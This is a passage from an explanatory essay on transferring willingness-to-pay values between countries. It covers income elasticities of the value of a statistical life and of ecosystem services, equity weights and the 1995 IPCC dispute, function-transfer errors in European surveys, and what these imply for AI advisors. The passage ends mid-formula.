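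In a World Bank study, *Value of a Statistical Life in Road Safety* (2014), Milligan, Kopp and colleagues tested whether rich and developing countries need separate equations. They used 123 survey estimates from developing countries and 185 from rich ones, all of which responded to the size of the risk. The income elasticity was 2.478 for developing countries and 0.693 for rich ones. At an income of $5,000 per person, the developing-country equation gives a value of a statistical life of about $200,000, while the rich-country equation gives about $3 million. The middle half of the developing-country equation's errors lay between −22% and +20%, which is good by the standards of benefit transfer. But the equation only covers incomes from $1,268 to about $20,000, so it excludes the poorest countries.

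Other goods have their own elasticities. For *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (2025), Drupp, Turk and colleagues searched more than 2,000 articles for surveys about ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as flood control, clean air or a place to walk. The 396 studies that reported both average income and average willingness to pay provided 735 pairs of figures from 74 countries. They estimated an elasticity of 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.72. By type of service, it ranged from 0.43 for water purification to 0.87 for spiritual and religious values. By region, it was 0.28 in Asia and about 0.8 in Europe and Africa. Without most of the control variables, the overall estimate falls to 0.38.

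| What researchers compared | Elasticity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death: richer and poorer people within surveys in rich countries | 0.1 to 0.4 | Hammitt and Robinson |
| Risk of death: wage studies within the United States | 0.5 to 0.7 | Viscusi and Masterman |
| Risk of death: wage studies elsewhere, mostly in rich countries | about 1.0 | Viscusi and Masterman |
| Risk of death: the United States from 1940 to 1980 | 1.5 to 1.7 | Hammitt and Robinson |
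| Risk of death: Mexico and the United States | 1.4 to 2.0 | Hammitt and Robinson |
| Risk of death: surveys in rich countries | 0.69 | Milligan and colleagues |
| Risk of death: surveys in developing countries | 2.48 | Milligan and colleagues |
| Ecosystem services: surveys in 74 countries | 0.59 | Drupp and colleagues |

The high figures probably reflect more than the effect of income. The Mexican range assumes that income explains the whole difference from American values, but the two countries may also differ in health care, job markets and attitudes to risk. Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations*, adds current mortality risk, health and life expectancy. Attributing these differences to income would bias an estimate of income's own effect, but it may help predict the value in another country if the differences tend to accompany lower income.

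A developer may therefore need two elasticities for the same good. The developer needs one estimated between countries to move a value from the United States to Kenya, and one estimated within a country to adjust the Kenyan average for a user who earns half the average Kenyan income. The second is likely to be lower. Estimates can conflict even within a single country. Hammitt and Robinson cite two surveys in China, one of which found elasticities of about 0.06 to 0.2 and the other about 1.4.

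### Does the elasticity change with income?

The elasticity could plausibly be higher among the poor, at least for the risk of death, because a family that spends nearly everything on food and shelter has little left to spend on small reductions in risk. As its income grows, it can put a growing share toward safety. Hammitt and Robinson point to a study of American workers by Kniesner and colleagues, in which the elasticity fell from 2.24 at the bottom of the distribution to 1.23 at the top. The workers at the bottom still earned about $20,300 a year, far more than most people in poor countries.

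Viscusi and Masterman found a similar pattern in their own data, where the elasticity fell from 2.58 among the lowest values of a statistical life to 0.35 among the highest. This evidence is indirect because they ranked the estimates by the value of a statistical life, not by income. When they tested directly whether the elasticity changes with income, they found no significant effect.

For ecosystem services, the elasticity may instead rise with income. Drupp and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.67 in the poorest quarter of their sample and 1.91 in the richest. This is weak evidence, since the 1.91 has a standard error of 0.54 and splitting the sample in half gives estimates of 0.68 and 0.71.

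If the elasticity changes with income, the single number in the formula has to be an average over the range between the two incomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the elasticity is 0.6 above an income of $12,000 and 1.5 below it. Scaling a value of $9.6 million from an income of $56,000 down to $12,000 and then to $600 gives about $43,000. A single elasticity of 1.19 gives the same answer in one step. An analyst who had only studied rich countries and used 0.6 for the whole range would get about $630,000.

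This may be why an elasticity of 1 often works tolerably across wide income gaps. *Study on benefit transfer in an international setting* (Czajkowski and Ščasný, 2010) examined how the elasticity varied with income in lake surveys from Poland, the Czech Republic and Norway, and found support for using 1 when incomes differ greatly. In Czajkowski's later comparison of nine European countries, a constant elasticity of 1 also gave the best transfers. More flexible curves sometimes fitted the survey data better, but they did not necessarily give better transfers.

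### A floor under low values

When the income elasticity is above 1, values fall proportionally faster than income, so estimates for very poor countries can be implausibly low. Hammitt and Robinson propose checking these estimates against the value of future consumption. The value of a statistical life should be at least that large, because someone who dies early loses all future consumption along with everything else that makes life worth living.

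They show this with a simple model. Let p be the chance of surviving, c the person's consumption if alive, and u(c) the utility of living with that consumption, with the utility of death set to zero. Expected utility is then p × u(c). A small rise in p adds u(c) for each unit of probability, and each dollar given up costs p × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing the gain by the cost gives

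Value of a statistical life = u(c) / [p × u′(c)]

If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the average dollar adds more than the last one. So u(c)/c is greater than u′(c), and the value of a statistical life is greater than c. If utility is the square root of consumption, for instance, the value is at least 2c. The argument fails if life at very low consumption is worse than death, a possibility that Hammitt and Robinson acknowledge.

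Hammitt and Robinson then applied the check to a range of countries, starting from a US value of $6.3 million and discounting future income at 3% a year. Liberia's income was $290 per person, and the average adult there could expect future income worth $6,773 today. An elasticity of 1.0 gives Liberia a value of $39,800, which passes. An elasticity of 1.5 gives $3,200, which fails because it is less than half of future income. The values for Uganda, Ethiopia and Mozambique also fall below future income at 1.5, and so do those for India and China at 2.0. Hammitt and Robinson recommend that analysts test how their conclusions change when they replace values that fail the check with future income or consumption.

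Burundi's $3,000 fails in the same way, because it is less than future income. Future income in the Liberian example is about 23 times annual income, and 23 times $260 is about $6,000. Milligan and colleagues' developing-country equation has the same problem, despite its small errors. It gives about $6,700, or five years' income, at the bottom of its range, and stays below 23 years' income until income reaches roughly $3,400. Either people in those surveys understated what safety is worth to them, or the simple model leaves out something about how very poor people decide. The floor at least keeps an advisor from treating a user's life as almost worthless because of a doubtful exponent.

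### Unequal incomes

The formula uses average incomes, but two countries with the same average can have very different distributions. Baumgärtner, Drupp and colleagues show in *Income inequality and willingness to pay for environmental public goods* that inequality lowers a population's willingness to pay for nature when people can readily substitute manufactured goods for environmental ones, and raises it when the two kinds of good complement each other. In the standard model, the income elasticity of willingness to pay is below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second.

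Average willingness to pay can depend on how income is distributed, even when average income stays the same. If two households each earn $50,000, both would pay the same amount. If one instead earns $10,000 and the other $90,000, and the income elasticity of willingness to pay is 0.6, the poorer household's willingness to pay falls by more than the richer household's rises, so the average drops by 10%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the average rises by 25%, and with an elasticity of exactly 1, it stays the same.

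Adjusting for income inequality reduces error only slightly in practice. Meya, Drupp and Hanley (2021), in *Testing structural benefit transfer*, used a multi-country water quality survey and found that the adjustment reduced transfer errors by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points on average. They call this minor compared with adjusting for average income. A developer with limited time would do better to get the elasticity and the incomes right. An advisor that knows its user's income needs the income distribution only to work out the national average it starts from.

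### Exchange rates and purchasing power

To compare incomes, the analyst has to put them in one currency. Market exchange rates reflect what currencies cost to buy, but rent, haircuts and bus fares are usually much cheaper in poor countries. Purchasing power parity corrects for this by converting money according to what it buys locally. At Łęgowskie Lake, the higher Norwegian figure was about nineteen times the Polish one at market exchange rates and about seven times after adjusting for price levels.

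Robinson and colleagues prefer purchasing power to exchange rates because it better reflects the resources people have to divide between safety and everything else. They warn that the choice can substantially affect results for poor countries. Viscusi and Masterman used exchange rates and report that switching to purchasing power would have raised their average for low-income countries only from $107,000 to $127,000.

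The choice matters less with their elasticity of 1.0. Dividing the formula by income on both sides gives a version that Robinson and colleagues also use:

Target value / target income = (study value / study income) × (target income / study income)^(elasticity − 1)

With an elasticity of 1, the last term equals 1 at any income. The value is then a fixed number of years' income, and in local money it is the same whether incomes are converted at exchange rates or by purchasing power. With any other elasticity, the choice of conversion changes the value. Hammitt and Robinson note that an income of $935 at exchange rates, the World Bank's ceiling for a low-income country at the time, was equivalent to about $1,700 in purchasing power. Using the higher figure raises the value, as a multiple of income, by about 35% with an elasticity of 1.5 and lowers it by about 26% with an elasticity of 0.5.

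Mixing the two conversions is a worse mistake. If an advisor calculated a value in purchasing-power dollars and compared it with a price converted at the exchange rate, it would overstate by a factor of 1.8 what a user in such a country would pay.

The choice of income figure can also matter. US national income per person was $45,850 in 2007, while personal income per person was $38,654. Czajkowski and Ščasný got better transfers using incomes measured at the survey sites than using GDP per person. This is a reason for an AI advisor to ask users roughly what they earn instead of inferring it from their country.

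### Which judgments have an income elasticity

The formula applies only to judgments the advisor can express as an amount of money the user would give up. These include the most a user should pay for a quieter hotel room, a water filter, an insurance policy or a safer car, as well as the value of time, which has its own elasticity.

Adjusting willingness to pay for income doesn't directly cover trade-offs between two things other than money. Suppose the advisor has to decide how many extra minutes a user should travel to avoid a dangerous road. The answer is the user's willingness to pay for the safety divided by their willingness to pay to save a minute. Both rise with income, and the ratio's income elasticity is the difference between theirs. If both elasticities are 1, a rich user and a poor user should accept the same detour, even though they would pay very different sums for the same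 safety. In the logit model, the price coefficient cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the coefficients for safety and time.

Judgments about how long to wait for a larger payment are expressed as a discount rate, which is a percentage. Poorer people may well be less able to wait, but the income-adjustment formula doesn't predict by how much. Factual answers and moral or political views have no income elasticity.

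Even for purchases, a developer can't take the elasticity directly from sales data. Economists have many estimates of how much more people buy as their income rises, but Hammitt and Robinson, citing Flores and Carson, point out that this differs from the income elasticity of willingness to pay. A richer person may buy far more bread without being willing to pay proportionately more for the same loaf. Gemini 3.1 Pro valued hotel club access at HK$849 a night. For a user with half the income, an elasticity of 0.6 would lower this to about HK$560 and one of 1.5 to about HK$300. A developer can't tell which is closer from the elasticities for deadly risks and ecosystem services.

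A standard reward model has no price coefficient to scale, so a developer can't apply the formula to its scores. The developer could instead apply the formula to explicit amounts, for example by giving the advisor a table of values adjusted to the user's income.

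## Whether poorer people's values should count for less

An income-adjusted value can correctly predict what people would pay and still be the wrong number to act on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value of a statistical life is $10 million in a country where people earn $50,000 a year and $1 million in one where they earn $5,000, as an income elasticity of 1 predicts. An AI advisor could use the $1 million figure to help someone in the poorer country decide how much to spend on a safer car. But if an aid agency used the same two figures to decide which country gets a vaccine, it would treat preventing one death in the richer country as worth preventing ten in the poorer one.

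### Advising one person

Say the safer car has airbags that cut the buyer's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. At $1 million, the airbags are worth $100 to this buyer. At the richer country's figure of $10 million, they would be worth $1,000, a fifth of a year's income. An advisor that used the higher figure could talk the buyer into paying $900 more than the airbags are worth to them. The money would have to come out of food, rent or medicine, and some of that spending may protect the buyer's life better than airbags do.

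An advisor helping someone with their own budget should therefore use that person's own trade-off, and the income-adjusted figure is a first guess at it. That guess, or even the figure the user states, can be too low if the user doesn't know how dangerous the local roads are. In that case the advisor should explain the risk and let the user think again, because using a figure measured abroad would not correct the misunderstanding.

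The same reasoning applies to a country whose citizens pay for their own safety through prices and taxes. Viscusi and Masterman argue that poorer countries cannot simply adopt American values, because income, life expectancy and social norms about risk differ.

### Dividing benefits between people

The figure means something different when one group pays and another benefits, or when two groups compete for the same money. Suppose a transport ministry can afford either a road that saves drivers 1,000 hours a week or a bus lane that saves poorer passengers 3,000. If drivers would pay $20 to save an hour and passengers $5, the road is worth $20,000 a week and the bus lane $15,000, so the ministry builds the road. If the gap between $20 and $5 comes only from income, the passengers lose because they have less money.

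Whether it is reasonable to use a higher value for richer people can depend on who pays. Viscusi and Masterman recount that in 1993 Viscusi raised the value of a statistical life for airline safety because airline passengers earn more than the workers in wage studies. If passengers pay for the extra safety through their fares, using the higher value gives them something they would buy anyway, but if taxpayers pay, it directs public money toward people because they are well off.

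Defenders of income-adjusted values say that using any other values overrides what people want. A poor family that would rather have $100 than a small cut in risk has reasons for that choice, and a government that uses the family's taxes to buy the risk reduction leaves the family worse off in its own judgment.

The main objection is that ability to pay is a poor measure of need. If one parent would pay $500 for cleaner air for an asthmatic child and another would pay $50 because that is all she has left after rent, the gap doesn't measure how badly the children need it. *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1997) summarises the critics' view that willingness to pay reflects any unfairness in the distribution of income.

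Defenders can reply that the remedy for poverty is money, because the second parent would rather have $500 in cash than cleaner air she values at $50. This is a good reply when somebody will actually hand over the cash, but between countries that seldom happens on the scale required. The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* likewise states that analysts can separate efficiency from fairness only if institutions exist, or could be created, to redistribute the costs.

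Another objection applies when one group harms another. Asking victims what they would pay to avoid pollution assumes that they have no right to be free of it. Researchers could instead ask how much compensation victims would accept, which their income does not cap in the same way. This would only reduce the problem, because the compensation people ask for also varies with income, as Fankhauser and colleagues point out.

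### The IPCC dispute of 1995

These arguments became an international dispute when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, was preparing its second report. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, and his colleagues had written a chapter on the damage climate change would do. According to Fred Pearce's (1995) New Scientist report, *Global row over value of human life*, they valued lives at from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones.

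India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to his counterparts in March. His letter opens the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995). He called the procedures "absurd and discriminatory" and rejected the idea that the value of a life should be proportional to income. He also objected that poor countries had not caused the problem, and that the economists had converted damage into dollars without allowing for purchasing power.

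In late July, at a meeting in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries refused to approve a summary of the chapter. They wanted one value for everyone, preferably the higher one. Both sides of the dispute included people from rich and poor countries. The Indian magazine Down To Earth named R. K. Pachauri of India's Tata Energy Research Institute among the economists. The Independent reported that Crispin Tickell, who advised the British prime minister on the environment, thought the calculations "ludicrous".

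David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. He told New Scientist that a common value might be legitimate but that the IPCC had not asked his team for one. He added that averaging the values would hardly change the overall conclusions, and that there was no scientific basis for valuing every life at the higher figure.

The choice could have affected policy. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, claimed that the chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2% of world output, while preventing the doubling would cost more than 2%. With totals that close, a higher value for lives in poor countries could reverse the comparison. David Pearce denied that his work was a case for inaction. Meyer also noticed that the chapter valued lives as if poor countries would stay poor, while other IPCC work assumed they would grow richer. Supporters of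 income adjustment should accept this criticism, since their formula raises the value of a life as incomes grow.

The summary that governments eventually accepted says there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives or how to add them up across countries. It also says the research came mainly from rich countries and was often extrapolated to poor ones, so the disputed figures were themselves a product of benefit transfer. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, Tol (2022) complains that the IPCC's leadership sided with governments instead of defending the research, and that the summary disowned the chapter. Tol is not a neutral source, since he co-wrote the 1997 reply to the critics with David Pearce and Fankhauser.

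Both sides had a case. The economists' figures may well have described what people would pay. But adding them across countries is a further step, and even according to the summary, the same rise in deaths gets a very different weight in different countries if analysts take income differences as given.

### Distributional weights

Fankhauser and colleagues proposed multiplying each country's measured willingness to pay by a weight before adding the countries' values together. Economists call this multiplier a distributional weight, or an equity weight in work on climate.

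The weight comes from the assumption that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol (2007), in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change*, use a standard form for the utility of a person who consumes c:

u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

The worth of one more dollar is the slope of this curve, c^(−η). The exponent η is therefore the percentage by which the worth of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by one percent. (When η is exactly 1, the utility function is the logarithm of c, and the slope is still c^(−η).) With income standing in for consumption, a dollar in the target population is worth this many dollars in the study population:

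Weight = (study income / target income)^η

Multiplying the income-adjusted value by this weight gives

Weighted value = study value × (target income / study income)^(elasticity − η)

If η equals the income elasticity of willingness to pay, the exponent is zero. The income adjustment and the weight then cancel, and a life in the target population counts the same as one in the study population. In the example, where incomes differ tenfold and the elasticity is 1, the results are:

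| η | Weight | Weighted value of a life in the poorer country | Deaths prevented there that count as much as one in the richer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 million | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | $3.2 million | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10 | $10 million | 1 |
| 1.5 | 32 | $32 million | 0.3 |

The cancellation depends on both exponents, and the elasticity is uncertain, as the previous section showed. If it is 0.6, people in the poorer country would pay about $2.5 million per statistical life, and an η of 1 raises this to $25 million. A developer who chose 1 believing that this made all lives count equally would count each death in the poorer country two and a half times as much as one in the richer country.

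No measurement alone can settle the value of η. Anthoff and colleagues explain that an η of 0 means indifference to inequality, an η of 1 gives equal importance to equal percentage changes, and a very large η means that only the poorest person matters. Researchers can estimate how fast the worth of extra money falls as people get richer from how they handle risk, or infer a society's aversion to inequality from its taxes and foreign aid. But a tax code can be unfair, and Anthoff and colleagues see no logical reason why a society's aversion to inequality must match what individual behaviour reveals.

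Researchers can also ask the public. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimated inequality aversion in the United Kingdom. In its example, two policies cost the same, but one moves 1,000 people from level 2 to level 3 of a scale and the other moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The median weights were 100 at level 2 and 50 at level 8, so the first policy has the larger weighted benefit (100,000 against 75,000) even though it helps fewer people. A weight that halves when the level quadruples implies an inequality aversion exponent of 0.5. The estimates were slightly higher among households with incomes above £60,000 (0.54) than among those below £20,000 (0.44). Britons might not give the same priority to poor people abroad.

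Treating lives equally also requires more than assuming that money matters less to the rich. In the simple survival model from the previous section, the value of a statistical life is u(c) / [p × u′(c)]. Multiplying by u′(c), the worth of an extra dollar, leaves u(c) / p, the utility of being alive divided by the chance of surviving. At the same chance of survival, a richer person's life still counts for more because they enjoy more utility. If utility is the square root of consumption, for example, a person who consumes ten times as much counts 3.2 times as much after weighting. To count the two equally, we must also assume that a death is equally bad however comfortable the life it ends. Fankhauser and colleagues likewise found that equal values fit a wide range of reasonable assumptions about utility and welfare, but not all.

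### Weighting the costs

Anthoff and colleagues stress that an analyst who weights benefits has to weight costs the same way. Suppose a safety programme in the poorer country costs $3 million for each death it prevents, and η is 1. If people in that country pay, their costs also get a weight of 10, so the programme has $10 million of benefits against $30 million of costs and fails, as it would without weights. If taxpayers in the richer country pay, it has $10 million of benefits against $3 million of costs and passes.

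Advising one person is the limiting case. The same person pays and benefits, so the weight multiplies both sides and cannot change the advice.

The weights also need a reference income. In the example, the weighted value of a life is $10 million everywhere when measured in dollars to people earning $50,000, and $1 million everywhere when measured in dollars to people earning $5,000. Either version ranks policies the same way if the analyst converts every cost and benefit, but it is a mistake to compare a benefit in one kind of dollar with a cost in the other. Anthoff and colleagues found that weighted estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide differed by two orders of magnitude depending on the reference region. They recommend using the income of whoever is weighing the costs and benefits.

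Recipients' own willingness to pay is still useful even when rich taxpayers fund the aid. If a programme costs $3 million and recipients value it at $1 million, the same money in cash would be worth three times as much to them. An aid agency can use weights to decide whom to help and local values to decide what to give them. The case for cash is weaker if donors have earmarked the money for health.

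### One common value

A simpler policy is to use the same value of a statistical life everywhere. The IPCC's 2001 *Working Group III* report describes this as the usual answer when analysts find different values unacceptable for a global policy decision. It cites Eyre and colleagues' estimate of a world average of about one million euros, and notes that using average values implies weights with an exponent of one. This is the cancellation result again, for the case where willingness to pay is proportional to income.

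The total depends heavily on which common value is used. Suppose the two countries in the example have equal populations and climate change kills 100 people in each. With income-adjusted values, the loss is $1.1 billion, and the poorer country's share is 9%. With the average value of $5.5 million, the loss is the same, but the poorer country's share rises to half. With the richer country's value of $10 million applied to both, the loss rises to $2 billion. The 1995 summary describes the same pattern for the world. Using a global average could leave total damage unchanged, while using the rich countries' value would multiply it several times.

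David Pearce's claim that averaging would change little therefore depends on where the deaths occur. If 150 of the 200 deaths are in the poorer country, the income-adjusted loss is $650 million, and averaging raises it by 69%.

Common values can override poorer people's own priorities, whereas weights preserve them. Suppose a programme in the poorer country can either prevent one death or save $9 million worth of farmers' crops. The farmers value preventing the death at $1 million, so they would choose the crops. With a common value of $10 million for lives and local prices for crops, the programme prevents the death and gives up harvests worth 1,800 years of average income. Weights multiply both of the farmers' figures by ten, to $10 million for the death and $90 million for the crops, so the programme saves the crops, as the farmers would.

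Using both methods at once would also be a mistake. Anthoff and colleagues cite the economist James Mirrlees's warning that estimated prices may already allow for the distribution of income. Applying a weight of 10 to a common value of $10 million would value a life in the poorer country at $100 million. Mirrlees also warned that favouring projects in a poor region may encourage people to stay somewhere with few prospects.

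### What official bodies do

Official bodies tend to use one value within a country and different values between countries. Viscusi and Masterman list the figures that American agencies published around 2016: $9.4 million at the Department of Transportation, $9.6 million at Health and Human Services and $9.7 million at the Environmental Protection Agency. Using an average like this gives a poor American's life the same value as a rich one's. Later generations' lives get a higher value if incomes grow, however. Hammitt and Robinson report that American regulators typically raise the value by 0.4 to 0.6% for each 1% that real incomes grow.

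The World Bank and the OECD have tied their base values to average incomes when comparing countries. The chapter on value transfer in the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes the income-adjustment formula as widely used.

The IPCC took the opposite approach after 1995. Its 2001 report suggested that a common average may be a way to reflect the equal value of lives in global policy, and left national decisions to be treated separately. The IPCC's next assessment (2007) described this suggestion as a recommendation to use uniform average weights to treat all human beings as equal.

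### What this asks of an AI advisor

The two sides can largely agree on how an AI should advise individuals. Someone who wants all lives to count equally has no reason to make a poor user spend as much on airbags as people in a rich country would. But the user's budget should limit only what the user pays for. A warning about a dangerous drug combination is free to the user, so a developer has no reason to let an advisor check for such dangers less carefully when the user has a low income.

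Supporters of income-adjusted values would want a ministry's AI advisor to use the citizens' own trade-offs, especially when the people who benefit also pay. Critics would want it to give every citizen's life or hour the same value, or to put explicit weights on costs as well as benefits. The advisor has to find out who pays before it picks a number, because the question may look the same whether the beneficiaries or someone else pays. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, some models price an hour differently from country to country. Those prices might suit a traveller choosing a bus, but an aid agency that used them to allocate money would be ranking populations.

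An aid agency's advisor doesn't always need to settle on an exponent. Suppose donors can pay to prevent one death in the richer country of the example or, at the same cost, four in the poorer one. Without weights, preventing the one death is valued at $10 million and preventing the four at $4 million. With an η of 0.5, the value for the four rises to about $13 million, and the ranking changes at an η of roughly 0.4. The advisor could report that threshold and leave the judgement to the officials, who may disagree about the right exponent but all put it above 0.4.

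## Adjusting for several differences at once

Populations differ in more than income. People near a Polish lake may be older than people near a Norwegian one, live further from the water or have more lakes to choose from. Function transfer can adjust for all of these differences together if the study survey recorded them and a census or map provides the same information for the target population. Across the literature, its median error is somewhat lower than that of carrying over a single figure, but the adjustment greatly reduced the error in some studies and increased it in others.

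### Predicting each country from the other four

In *Making benefit transfers work*, Bateman, Brouwer and colleagues tested function transfer using the same water quality survey in Belgium, Denmark, Norway, the UK and Lithuania. Each respondent said what they would pay for a small improvement and for a large one, which would bring twice the length of river up to the highest quality. This produced about 5,800 answers.

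Their working paper compares two equations. The first contains only the factors that should matter everywhere according to economic theory: the size of the improvement, the distance from the person's home to the river, the distance to the nearest similar alternative, and household income. All four had the expected effect. For example, people paid less if they lived far from the river and more if they lived far from an alternative. The second equation adds age and whether the person lives in a town, and it fitted the survey data better. Older people paid less and townspeople paid more.

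To predict Lithuania's answers, the researchers fitted each equation to data from the other four countries and applied it to Lithuania's characteristics. They did the same for every other country. They also tried unit value transfer, which uses the plain average of the other four countries' answers as the prediction.

| Country predicted | Simple average | Theory-chosen equation | Equation with age and urban residence |
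|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 430% | 41% | 41% |
| Belgium | 47% | 72% | 80% |
| Denmark | 13% | 68% | 94% |
| Norway | 40% | 79% | 101% |
| UK | 50% | 42% | 71% |
| Average error | 116% | 61% | 77% |
| Average error with Lithuania left out of the study | 47% | 69% | 68% |

The theory-chosen equation has the lowest average error when Lithuania is included, and the simple average has the lowest when Lithuania is excluded. But the choice of method should depend on the country the analyst wants to predict, because overall error doesn't show how well a method works for each country. Even with Lithuania in the data, the simple average was better for Belgium, Denmark and Norway. Across the four richer countries, the simple average's error averaged about 38%, against 65% for the theory-chosen equation. The equation has the lower error overall because the simple average was more than five times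 too high for Lithuania.

Bateman and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each method handles the quirks of a sample. Averaging smooths them out, whereas a few unusual respondents can shift an equation's coefficients. Similar countries need little correction, so adjusting between them may add more error than it removes. Lithuania was much poorer than the others, so even a rough correction for income helped.

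This explanation is reasonable, but it probably can't account for such large differences. An ordinary regression equation predicts the study average for anyone with average characteristics. So if two countries are similar, the equation should give nearly the same answer as the simple average, even if a coefficient is badly estimated, because the coefficient multiplies a small difference.

The researchers also tried the theory-chosen equation without income. Its errors were 92 to 103% in the four richer countries and 80% in Lithuania. An equation that always predicted zero would have an error of 100% in every country. The reported errors don't show whether predictions were too high or too low, but this pattern suggests that the equations predicted too little in every country, which would make them look bad in rich countries and good in Lithuania. The direction of the reversal is therefore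 more believable than its size.

The four richer countries weren't interchangeable either. Even without Lithuania, the simple average was 93% off for the UK, where people paid less than in the other three. When the researchers transferred values between single countries and applied the equivalence test with a 20% tolerance, every pair failed except Denmark with Norway and, for the large improvement only, Denmark with Belgium.

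### Illness in Europe

Adjusting made almost no difference in the health surveys of Ready and colleagues. People in the Netherlands, Norway, England, Portugal and Spain said what they would pay to avoid episodes of illness, from a day of itchy eyes to a stay in hospital. The adjustment accounted for income, education, sex, age, children and several measures of health.

Ready and Navrud, in *Morbidity Value Transfer*, averaged each method's errors over 20 transfers. They left out Spain because its survey described some of the episodes differently. The simple average was off by 38.2%, and adjusting it for income, with an elasticity of 1, reduced the error to 37.7%. An equation evaluated for the average resident of the target country was off by 38.4%. Evaluating it for each resident and then averaging the results raised the error to 41.9%. An earlier report on the same project, *Benefits Transfer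 and the Economic Valuation of Environmental Damage* by Pearce, Dubourg and colleagues, put the errors at 36% without adjustment and 44% with it.

Some of this error is sampling noise, but most of it reflects real differences between the countries. Ready and Navrud calculated that two identical surveys in the same country would differ by 16% on average. Because the squares of independent errors roughly add up, removing that noise would only reduce the error from 38% to about 34 or 35%.

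The adjustments failed because income didn't predict differences between countries the way it did within them. Within countries, richer people were willing to pay more to avoid illness. But people in Spain and Portugal, which were much poorer than the other three countries, were often willing to pay more. For instance, the Portuguese would pay £70 to avoid a day of itchy eyes, while the British would pay £14. Adjusting the British figure for Portugal's lower income would reduce it, making it an even worse estimate for Portugal.

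Ready and Navrud also used the equations to predict what a person with identical measured characteristics would pay in each country. The predictions would have matched if those characteristics had explained the differences between countries, but the split between north and south became clearer. Values in Spain and Portugal were significantly higher than in the three northern countries in 23 of 31 comparisons, while the northern countries differed from one another in only 1 of 15. Sick pay, health care or attitudes to illness might explain the split, but the surveys can't show which.

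Something similar may have happened in Bangkok. Ready and Navrud describe a study by Chestnut and colleagues, who found that people there would pay about as much as Americans to avoid a day of respiratory illness, though their incomes were roughly a quarter as high. The American studies used different questionnaires, so this comparison is less reliable than the European one.

### Two kinds of difference

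Two populations can value something differently because they contain different kinds of people. They can also do so because people with the same characteristics value it differently. The gap between them is the sum of the two:

Measured target value − study value = (predicted target value − study value) + (measured target value − predicted target value)

The first bracket, the only one that adjustment corrects for, is the change the equation predicts from the target population's characteristics. The second is the equation's error, which arises because income, age and the other recorded characteristics affect values differently in the target population or because something unrecorded also affects them.

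Whether it reduces the error therefore depends on the signs of the two brackets. The table shows two invented cases, both starting from a study value of $100.

| | Predicted after adjustment | Measured locally | Error without adjustment | Error with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both differences lower the value | $60 | $40 | 150% | 50% |
| The differences work in opposite directions | $80 | $130 | 23% | 38% |

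Even if the equation in the second row is correct about the effect of income, copying the study value still gives a better answer, because its two errors partly cancel and the adjustment removes only one. Adjusting always helps when the two differences have the same sign, but when they have opposite signs it helps only if the difference due to characteristics is more than twice the size of the other.

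Lithuania resembles the first row, and Portugal the second. For Belgium, Denmark, Norway and the UK, the characteristics explain little either way. Bateman and colleagues' full equation, fitted to all five countries together, includes a term for each country that captures what the other variables leave unexplained. At the same income and the same distances, people in Belgium were willing to pay more than people in the UK, and the gap was as large as the equation would predict from about €50,000 of extra income a year. Correcting for the actual income difference between the two countries can't close that gap.

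The second kind of difference was large in Lithuania too. In the same equation, adding income shrank the unexplained gap between Lithuania and Denmark by only about a fifth. This is another reason to doubt that good adjustment alone reduced the Lithuanian error from 430% to 41%.

Statisticians call the first kind of difference covariate shift (a covariate is a recorded characteristic) and the second conditional shift. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023) describes a way to measure the first. The researcher gives some people in one study more weight than others, so that the group's characteristics match those in the other study. The part of the gap between the studies' results that disappears is due to those characteristics.

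Experiments in psychology suggest that this part is often small. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories around the world repeated the same experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result from the other's, adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. They also calculated ranges that should have contained the actual result 95% of the time, but did so less often. For some experiments, the adjusted ranges did worse than ranges that ignored the differences between sites, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite research on welfare-to-work programmes in which people's characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

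More usefully for transfers, they found that the observed differences give some indication of how large the hidden ones are. They divided each kind of shift by the ordinary variation between people, and on that scale the conditional shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. Adjusting may still achieve little. Suppose that observed characteristics account for differences between people of about $10 (one standard deviation) and everything else for $40. If both shift by half a standard deviation, adjusting corrects $5 and misses $20.

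An analyst could use this as a rule of thumb. If the target population differs from the study population by about half a standard deviation on the recorded characteristics, the analyst would also allow for a hidden shift of up to half a standard deviation, or $20 either way in the example. Jin and colleagues warn against using the rule where the samples differ by design, such as students in one place and middle-aged people in another. The laboratories in their data were all trying to run the same study, so the rule may allow for too small a shift between countries as different as Norway and Burundi.

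### The condition for a valid transfer

Researchers in causal inference have worked out exactly when an adjusted transfer is correct, a problem they call transportability. The main example in *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) is a treatment tested in a randomised trial in Los Angeles and considered for use in New York, where people are older. If age is the only relevant difference, the analyst can average the effects measured at each age in Los Angeles, weighting each by that age's share of New York's population.

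The same formula describes function transfer. Let x be the offer in a survey (a cleaner river at a certain price), y the person's response and z the person's characteristics. P stands for probabilities in the study population and P* for probabilities in the target population. The notation do(x) means that the researcher sets the offer, as in an experiment. The transport formula is

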